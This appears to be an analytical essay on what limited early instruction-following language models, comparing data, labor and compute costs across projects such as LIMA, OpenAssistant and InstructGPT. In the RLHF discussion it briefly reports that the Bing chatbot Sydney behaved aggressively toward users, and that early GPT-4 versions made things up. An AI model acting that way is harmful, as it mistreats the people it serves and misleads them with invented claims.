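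The employees wrote about 15,000 prompts with answers, close to the 14,378 demonstrations in InstructGPT's dataset. They worked in seven of the ten categories that OpenAI had found among its customers' prompts, so their company already had a list of what people wanted from a language model. At 5 to 15 minutes each, the work took 1,250 to 3,750 hours.

Dolly 2.0 started from Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters. In *dolly-v2-12b*, Databricks describes Dolly 2.0 as not state of the art but surprisingly good at following instructions, unlike the base model. Its training data included no answers from another model, but took about as much labor as OpenAI's demonstrations. Dolly 2.0 is evidence that a company without OpenAI's customers or screened contractors could collect such data, but only weak evidence that it could have done so with less labor.

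*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, rated messages and ranked replies. The volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards, and moderators watched a "Trollboard" of users whose contributions drew complaints. The published dataset contains 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People wrote 152,867 of the messages.

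Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks. At one minute each, that is about 10,400 hours, which is within the range estimated for InstructGPT's whole dataset. The true figure is probably higher, because the 69,614 assistant messages often required research. As in OpenAI's projects, a small number of people did a large share of the work.

OpenAssistant had plenty of prompts but too few replies, the opposite of OpenAI's shortage in 2020. Writing an opening prompt was so popular that the organizers held a lottery to decide which prompts would go forward. When the researchers published the data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were still in the lottery and contained only a prompt. Volunteers readily write requests for an assistant, although those requests may not match what customers need, and answering them takes longer.

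The models did well in some tests and badly in others.

| Model | Chat rating from pairwise comparisons | OpenAI's public test collection | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| OpenAssistant, Falcon (40 billion parameters) | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| OpenAssistant, LLaMA (30 billion), with RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| OpenAssistant, Pythia (12 billion) | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

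The Falcon model scored higher than ChatGPT in the chat rating but solved only an eighth as many programming problems. Gudibande and colleagues warned about this pattern, but here people had written the training answers.

RLHF brought less uniform gains than OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by other people, while OpenAI's contractors ranked the model's own answers. If so, free rankings of other text could not fully replace the rankings OpenAI paid for, which were useful because they addressed the model's actual mistakes.

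### One thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without rankings or reinforcement learning. The paper tested what it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in base training and that further training only teaches it which style to use with people.

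They took most of the examples from public websites.

| Source | Examples | Average answer in tokens | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | 527 | The sites' users |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | The site's contributors |
| Reddit's writing-prompts forum | 150 | 274 | The forum's users |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 | Makers of the original datasets, with slight edits |
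| Written for the project | 200 | 334 | The researchers |

The filtering was strict. From Stack Exchange, for instance, software took highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped those written in the first person. The researchers gave their own answers a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. (Their introduction counts 250 examples as written by hand, which includes the 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.)

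LIMA's 1,000 examples are long. Multiplying the averages by the counts gives about 685,000 tokens of answers, slightly more than the 623,000 in InstructGPT's 14,378 demonstration items. The two projects counted tokens differently, and LIMA's training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, so the totals are only roughly comparable. LIMA avoided labor like OpenAI's mainly by choosing text that other people had already written for free, as FLAN's template writers did. The researchers still describe writing their own 200 answers as laborious and hard to scale up.

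Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Since the base model was the same, this suggests that a small set of careful human answers can work better than a large set of model-generated ones, although crowdworkers may have preferred LIMA partly because its answers were longer.

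The researchers then varied the data on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness on a six-point scale:

- Filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point.
- Varied Stack Exchange questions beat wikiHow's, which are all requests for instructions.
- Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples sixteenfold brought no improvement.

*LIMA* remains the standard example of this idea. In its experiment, adding examples of the same kind did not help, but neither did using fewer, and the smaller model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000. These findings support a narrower claim than the one in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial that presents *LIMA* as a way to improve generalization by training on fewer, more general examples.

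A few examples of the right kind could help a lot. After the researchers added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, the share of excellent replies in live chats rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. LIMA was weaker on safety, with only 13 training examples of refusal. It responded safely to 80% of sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. OpenAI had focused its screening of contractors on this kind of sensitive material.

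LIMA's answers came from people, so its results can't be explained by answers borrowed from another model. Its base model is still a serious confound, because Zhou and colleagues did not train GPT-3 on the same 1,000 examples. Self-Instruct allows an indirect comparison, since GPT-3 kept improving until about 16,000 instructions. But Self-Instruct's data was noisier and its answers averaged only 19 words, so the base model is only one possible reason it needed more examples. Zhou and colleagues also knew what a good assistant sounded like, because several were available by April 2023.

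### Instruction-following without instruction data

Other researchers tried to do without instruction tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, began by measuring how much it changes a model's choice of words. They gave 1,000 requests to a chat-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, then used the untuned Llama 2 to predict each token of the answers. The tuned model's token was the untuned model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and "Remember", and clustered near the start of answers.

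These figures understate the effect of tuning, because the untuned model was predicting the next token of an answer that the tuned model had already begun. A base model's main failure is that it often doesn't begin an answer, and a change in the first few words can determine whether it does.

The same team then placed a fixed prompt, which they call URIAL, in front of each request. It consists of an introduction and three sample answers. With it, untuned models did as well as or better than tuned versions of Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the team had rewritten the sample answers in the structured, polite style of ChatGPT and GPT-4 after observing that people prefer it.

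OpenAI had also given GPT-3 an introductory text, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The later success could come from better base models, ChatGPT's example, or more effort on the prompt, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reduced the data further. It trained models on answers alone, with the requests removed, and the models still learned to follow instructions. So did models trained on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. A few hand-written rules that adjusted a base model's word probabilities also made it follow instructions.

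That seems to conflict with the FLAN experiments, in which removing the instructions made results on new tasks much worse. But FLAN's answers were often labels or short phrases, which teach a model little about replying to a person. The newer base models may also have needed less teaching.

Base models can supply prompts too. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 prompts and had a base model write 100 million more. Common requests dominated the result, so the researchers grouped the prompts into a million clusters and drew at most one from each per round of training. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took human-written web pages as answers and had a model write an instruction to fit each page. On a public ranking, the resulting model beat all other LLaMA models that had not been trained on another model's answers. Both methods would have eased OpenAI's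 shortage of prompts, but neither group tested its method on a base model from 2020.

### A chatbot for $100

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small chatbot from scratch, including its base model. He calls it the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy (Goldman 2025, *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*). According to Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, the $100 pays for four hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which rents for about $24 an hour. The resulting model can hold a conversation. A model trained for twelve hours, for about $290, slightly outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

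The whole $100 nanochat budget goes to computing time, with nothing for writing or collecting text, so the project offers little evidence of what that work would have cost in 2020. It separates an assistant's manner from its ability more clearly than any other project here, because a few hours of training produce a model that can converse but has roughly the knowledge of a model from before GPT-3.

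### Checking the confounds

| Project | Base model compared with GPT-3 | Answers borrowed from a tuned model | Web text with assistant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | The same | No | No |
| Alpaca | Newer, 1/25 the size | Yes | Little, if any |
| First Dolly | Newer, 1/29 the size | Yes | No |
| Dolly 2.0 | Newer, 1/15 the size | No | Little, if any |
| OpenAssistant | Newer, up to about a quarter the size | Only a small share of messages | Little, if any |
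| LIMA | Newer, about a third the size | No | Little, if any |
| URIAL | Newer, up to 40% of the size | Style only | Possible |

Size is a poor guide to strength, because developers trained many of the newer models on much more text than GPT-3 had seen.

There is little evidence for the web-text confound. Gudibande and colleagues found that ChatGPT conversations were widely posted online by May 2023, but developers collect a base model's training text months before they release the model. Alpaca and LIMA used LLaMA, which Meta released within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The confound should matter more for work from 2024 onward, including *ALMA* and nanochat.

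Self-Instruct is the only project in the table that avoids all three confounds, but it replaced only the demonstrations, not the rankings that made up most of the estimated labor on InstructGPT. AlpacaFarm replaced rankings with the judgments of models that people had already trained, and OpenAssistant collected them from volunteers with mixed results. LIMA used no rankings and compared well with text-davinci-003, but it had a newer base model. None of these projects shows that a group with only GPT-3 could have obtained the benefit of OpenAI's rankings without similar work.

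## Whether labor cost, prompts, ideas or compute set the pace

Most of the groups that built cheap assistants from late 2022 on had newer base models and could copy ChatGPT's style, so their low costs don't show what delayed the first instruction-following models. A more direct test is to ask, for each factor, whether a developer with more of it and everything else unchanged would have produced an instruction-following model sooner. If so, that factor limited the pace.

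The factor that set the pace depends on the developer, since OpenAI owned GPT-3 and a university group did not, and on the date. The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 and OpenAI's instruction-following beta of January 2021 divide the years from 2017, when RLHF first worked, to ChatGPT into three intervals.

The test can miss factors that matter only in combination. A developer in 2018 with all of InstructGPT's human data but no strong base model would have gained little. A developer with a strong base model who had not thought of instruction tuning might also have gained little.

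Factors other than labor cost, prompts, ideas and compute may also have set the pace. Skill in managing the people who label data may have been scarce, and companies may have given building these datasets a low priority.

### 2017 to mid-2020: ideas waiting for a base model

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. So the expected cost of labor discouraged people before anyone had measured it. In the 2017 project, people chose between short clips of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and the program learned from their choices. Christiano had considered simulating the human feedback,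 but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

He wanted to apply the method to language models by the first half of 2018, an estimate he now calls about 2.5 times too optimistic. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, helped him build a prototype on an LSTM, an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving took up the work in 2018 and in 2019 finished its first project, in which the models learned to copy sentences. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

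More money for labelers would not have made the LSTM prototype succeed, but a better base model might have. By this test, base models limited the pace during this period. Labor cost limited it only to the extent that its reputation discouraged people.

Posing tasks in ordinary language also came early. In 2018, researchers at Salesforce published decaNLP, a set of ten tasks that a single model had to learn, each written as a question about a passage. They phrased translation, for example, as a question asking for the German version of an English text. A FLAN template does much the same. Wei and colleagues distinguish FLAN from such work, which mostly aimed to build one model for many known tasks rather than to handle new ones, and generally did not try to use the knowledge in a pretrained language model.

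A model trained on several question-answering datasets may do well on a new one but still be unable to do a new task, such as summarizing or classifying. UnifiedQA, a 2020 project, put 20 question-answering datasets into one fixed format. In discussing this project, Sanh and colleagues write that models trained on a single format typically do not generalize to new wordings or to tasks the format can't express.

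#### Schulman's remark

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on ChatGPT, later estimated that, "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. In the interview, quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he supported this by mentioning nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute or the size of the team.

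He is probably right about the number of people, since the code is short, but compute is harder to dismiss as a constraint. nanoGPT reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2 on one machine, but that model is far less capable than GPT-3.5. Chuan Li's estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 assumed Nvidia's V100 processors at $1.50 an hour, or about 3.1 million processor-hours. That is roughly four months on 1,000 processors. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017, so a few people could have found the hardware in 2018 or 2019, perhaps at a higher price, but only with a wealthy backer.

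The backer would also have needed a reason to pay. The blogger dynomight contrasts early language models with the moon landing, which engineers understood well enough to justify a huge investment in a distant goal. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models, what they would cost, how long they would take or how good they might become. Progress therefore came in small steps, and the uncertainty began to decrease only around 2018.

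Schulman's history supports this reply. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that he already believed in scaling when OpenAI finished GPT-2, but wasn't convinced it would revolutionize everything. He moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. If someone with his access to GPT-2 waited for more evidence, an outside investor in 2018 would probably have waited too. The hindsight in his scenario is a great advantage because it includes knowing that the expensive run will succeed.

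### How large the base model had to be

Published results are mixed on whether a small base model is enough for instruction tuning. If it is, lack of compute can't have delayed anyone for long after 2019.

| Base model | Parameters | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT, used for FLAN | 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion | The same model without tuning | Worse on unseen tasks |
| LaMDA-PT, used for FLAN | 68 billion, 137 billion | The same model without tuning | Better on unseen tasks |
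| T5, used for T0 | 3 billion, 11 billion | The same model without tuning | Better on unseen tasks |
| GPT-3 with InstructGPT's training | 1.3 billion | Untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion | Contractors preferred the smaller model |

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has capacity left to learn to follow instructions in general.

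T0's results at 3 and 11 billion parameters conflict with this explanation. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues give two possible reasons. T0's base model, T5, was first trained to fill in missing text, which earlier research had found much more effective than starting with next-word prediction alone. T0's templates were also more varied than FLAN's.

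The two teams also used different baselines. Sanh and colleagues tested the untuned T5 on the same templates as T0, many of which read like instructions. Wei and colleagues considered the untuned LaMDA-PT unsuited to natural instructions, so they gave it the prompts that OpenAI had designed for GPT-3. T0's measured gain therefore includes the benefit of learning to handle instructions, while FLAN was compared with a baseline that received prompts in a suitable format. If Wei and colleagues also used GPT-3 prompts for the baseline in their size experiment, part of the conflict comes from this difference in measurement, though neither team tested this.

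Anthropic's researchers later found a pattern like FLAN's with RLHF. Their smaller models did worse on academic tests after RLHF, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests that included no solved examples.

#### What the 1.3-billion-parameter result implies

Ouyang and colleagues write that making a language model bigger does not inherently make it better at following a user's intent. Their best evidence is that their contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's note from soon after the paper came out, goes further and describes the result as equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters. But the contractors were judging answers to customers' requests, and the smaller model was better at responding to these, even though it lacked the larger one's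 knowledge, because untuned GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it.

The result leaves open whether GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could have become an instruction-following model in 2019. It was large enough, but it was trained on only about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, while every size of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. The small InstructGPT therefore started from a much better-trained model of about the same size.

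If compute scales in proportion to parameter count, training a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens takes about 27 petaflop/s-days, or $34,000 at Li's price. Training the base for OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model would have cost about $157,000. The total of around $190,000 is within the estimated range for the contractors' pay, $82,000 to $246,000. A group that settled for the 1.3-billion-parameter version would therefore have spent about half its budget on labor. OpenAI's labor looks cheap mainly because the company compared it with the cost of its largest model.

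Some methods did require large models. In a comment under his post, Christiano writes that he expected methods more ambitious than RLHF, such as training AI systems through debate, to start working with Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, but he was off by about a factor of 100.

#### Who had a large base model

OpenAI had GPT-3 by May 2020 and sold access to it without releasing the model. By the end of 2021, Google had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT, and Naver in South Korea had announced a large Korean model. Wei and colleagues thank a colleague for sharing some computing resources, which suggests that even inside Google, access depended partly on personal connections. Few others could have trained their base model, LaMDA-PT, which took 2.49 trillion tokens and an estimated 451 megawatt-hours of electricity.

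Google released T5 for anyone to download in October 2019. The T0 project used it with computing credits that Google donated to Hugging Face, and ran its evaluations on a French public supercomputer. From December 2021, OpenAI also let its API customers fine-tune GPT-3 for a fee. Self-Instruct used that service a year later and spent less than $1,000 in total. Any group with a small grant could have done the same during that year, so outsiders in 2022 lacked the idea of having GPT-3 write its own training data, or the confidence that it would work, rather than compute or labor.

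### Mid-2020 to early 2021: eight months at OpenAI

OpenAI took about eight months to go from the GPT-3 paper to its instruction-following beta. Writing all of InstructGPT's demonstrations took 3,600 hours by the higher estimate, which is little more than two weeks' work for 40 people. One round of supervised fine-tuning at GPT-3's size cost about $6,200 in compute. Free labor or free compute would have saved the company weeks at most.

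Nor did OpenAI have to wait for customers' prompts, since its contractors invented the prompts for the first model.

The remaining constraint is the time it takes to hire people, write guidelines for them and correct early mistakes. OpenAI had already learned much about this work from its summarization projects of 2019 and 2020. A company without this experience might have repeated the mistakes and lost a year. Mastering labeling earlier would not have brought OpenAI's beta forward much, because GPT-3 arrived only in May 2020.

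#### Did anyone know that tuning would carry over to new tasks?

In mid-2020, a university group had access to most of what T0 later used. It could download T5 and convert public datasets with templates that took a few thousand dollars' worth of labor. T0 started from a version of T5 trained on another 100 billion tokens to make it better at ordinary text generation, but that was only a tenth of T5's original training. The group lacked evidence that instruction tuning would help on tasks the model had not been trained on.

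Results published in 2020 gave little reason to expect FLAN's success. In October, Efrat and Levy, at Tel Aviv University, introduced the Turking Test, which gave GPT-2 written instructions of the kind crowdworkers receive. The tasks ranged from returning a particular word of a sentence to writing new examples for SNLI and SQuAD. GPT-2 did badly on all of them and often ignored the instruction. A month later, Weller and colleagues published ZEST, on which the best model reached the target score for only 12% of the test questions. The two studies tested different things, since GPT-2 had no instruction tuning and the ZEST model had been trained on similar questions.

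GPT-3 was more encouraging, but its performance depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. Sanh and colleagues later tested it on the language-inference dataset RTE with ten templates. The one copied from OpenAI's paper gave 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine had a median of 53%. Guessing gives about 50%.

The first published sign of success was Natural Instructions in April 2021. Its small model did better on unseen tasks when given instructions but still made many basic mistakes. Wei and colleagues call this result promising and say it suggested that the approach could work at a smaller scale. Strong evidence followed with FLAN in September and T0 in October. T0 was also tested on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers had built to be difficult and varied, with tasks such as solving logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. On 13 of the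 14, at least one version of T0 beat every untuned model that Google had supplied for comparison.

OpenAI had private evidence from its beta by January 2021 but did not describe the method fully for another year. If it had published immediately, academic groups would probably have moved sooner. So the idea was already available in 2020, but there was little proof that it worked. Outside OpenAI, that lack of proof best passes the test for what set the pace.

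The best argument against giving ideas so much weight is that two unconnected teams published nearly the same method, as FLAN and T0, within about six weeks of each other. This suggests that many researchers could see the next step once GPT-3 showed what a large base model could do, and that no single insight was holding the field back. If so, the proof would have come at about the same time whoever supplied it. But both teams started work only after GPT-3, so the coincidence is weaker evidence of what researchers would have tried in 2018 or 2019.

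### Early 2021 to late 2022: prompts, labelers and money

After the beta opened, customers could supply the realistic prompts that OpenAI had lacked. It is uncertain how much these prompts helped. Ouyang and colleagues report no test that isolates their effect, and their demonstration-only model, trained mostly on prompts written by contractors, had already beaten the FLAN and T0 models.

Anthropic's experience partly substitutes for the missing experiment. It had no customers to draw on, paid crowdworkers to talk to its models, and published work on a capable assistant in April 2022. Abundant customer prompts were therefore helpful but not essential. OpenAI learned from them what people wanted from a language model. Databricks later built its own dataset around seven of OpenAI's ten categories of use, which a group paying people to invent requests would otherwise have had to guess.

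#### Whether money for labor was short

Researchers in this period often gave cost as the reason for a decision. Wei and colleagues reused existing datasets because creating new ones would be resource-intensive, OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison to limit costs, and the summarization team considered a fair trial of paid demonstrations prohibitively expensive. These statements show that cost shaped the data, but not that it delayed the models.

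The contractors' pay was small compared with what GPT-3 cost OpenAI. A university would have compared it with annotation budgets of the time, such as $9,000 for ZEST and $60,000 for DROP. InstructGPT's data would have cost one and a half to four times as much as DROP's, not counting researchers' time or vendor fees. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for it, but an ordinary group could not have raised that much for an unproven idea.

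Academic groups relied on volunteers, which was slow. Super-NaturalInstructions took from mid-2021 to April 2022 to collect, check and publish. A grant large enough to hire full-time staff might have saved several months. Labor cost probably limited university groups that wanted a broad collection of their own, but it did not stop them from building an instruction-following model, such as T0.

#### Whether few people knew how to run the labeling

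Few organizations used RLHF on language models before ChatGPT, which is some evidence that the skill was scarce. A critic commenting on Christiano's post claims that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only laboratory besides OpenAI to have set up the process. But DeepMind also published Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first project on language models before moving to DeepMind, co-wrote the Sparrow paper. All three efforts thus involved people who had learned the method at OpenAI.

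Another possible explanation for the same fact is that few people elsewhere thought RLHF was worth trying. Some evidence suggests that the labeling could be done less carefully. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, but the assistant still improved. OpenAI's unscreened second group of contractors agreed with one another more often than the screened group did.

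The design of the task may have mattered more than the management. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's instruction-following models had a poorly defined job, completing a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the model and the people labeling its answers. With chat, people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so the labels were easier to produce and the resulting model had a more coherent personality. If he is right, switching to conversation in 2020 would have made good labels easier to get, even without better screening or supervision.

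### Whether demonstrations alone would have been enough

OpenAI's contractors spent most of their time on rankings for RLHF. The January 2021 beta used only demonstrations, so RLHF can't have delayed the first instruction-following model. It could have delayed ChatGPT, if ChatGPT needed RLHF.

Christiano's post responds to the charge that RLHF research sped up dangerous AI progress. He thinks it mostly did not, partly because the method was not very important commercially at the time. He writes that "imitation learning works nearly as well" and that other workarounds fix many of the obvious problems. He is also certain that someone would have developed RLHF eventually.

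The critic in the comments replied that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that if it had been an obvious step, other laboratories would have taken it in the year and a half between the two. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens the argument.

Christiano disputed the premise because OpenAI's base models had improved significantly in the meantime. He had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned by supervised training, with text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, and judged the difference real but modest. He thought ChatGPT's reception owed more to its training to converse directly with users, its ease of access, and the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He believed supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

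The critic doubted that anyone could write demonstrations that reliably steered a model away from controversial or offensive answers. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively toward some users, and another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Relying on that guess, the critic called Sydney economically unviable and treated it as an example of what supervised training alone produces.

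A reply in the thread held that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA of early 2022 did not, and neither of those had RLHF. Other commenters suggested that both sides could be partly right. RLHF may improve a typical answer only a little and still prevent many of the worst ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Ordinary benchmarks report averages, so they would not show the difference.

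In OpenAI's own measurements, RLHF did better than Christiano's summary suggests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-only model nearly three times out of four, although they had also supplied InstructGPT's training data. The best evidence for Christiano's view is LIMA, which did well against text-davinci-003 without RLHF, but LIMA had a newer base model.

Schulman took a position between the two. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come decently close, but not with a single round of training on human-written data, because a model has trouble imitating even excellent answers if they are unlike what it would produce itself. For training without reinforcement learning, he would have wanted several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers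 and developers trained it on the results.

Repeated editing takes people's time in every round, so skipping RLHF would not necessarily have saved many hours of labor. It would have spared developers from having to train a reward model and deal with the unstable training that came with it, which are problems of engineering skill more than of money.

### The priority given to chat

Schulman also describes the last part of the third interval. His team concluded from WebGPT, OpenAI's project on answering questions with web searches, that the next version should be conversational, because people want to ask follow-up questions and a model sometimes needs to ask for clarification. The team built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022. They worked on it for most of the year, let friends and family use it, and considered a public release.

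GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The versions tuned to follow instructions excited people at OpenAI, who "forgot about chat for a little while", Schulman told Patel. But these versions made things up and occasionally produced what he calls unhinged outputs, so they weren't ready for the public. The team later combined the instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both.

About ten months passed between the end of GPT-3.5's training and ChatGPT's release. More labor, prompts or compute would probably not have shortened this period much, but prioritizing the chat assistant might have. Schulman thought that OpenAI's other RL-trained model, released slightly earlier, would have been decently close to ChatGPT if given a chat interface, though worse at facts and at recognizing its own limits.

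Google's position was similar in one respect. It had a conversational model, LaMDA, built on the same base model as FLAN, but Schulman remembers it more as a chatbot for fun uses, such as taking on a persona, than as a practical assistant. Wei and colleagues list the cost of running a 137-billion-parameter model as a limitation of FLAN. If Google saw no product in instruction-following, it had little reason to pay that cost for millions of users.

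Giving the assistant low priority may have been reasonable given what people knew. Nobody had yet seen millions of people adopt a general assistant, and releasing an unreliable one could have damaged the company. Some of the ten months also went into making the model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge, which Schulman says was one of the things that excited him about chat. He does not say how much of the time that work took and how much passed with the project neglected.
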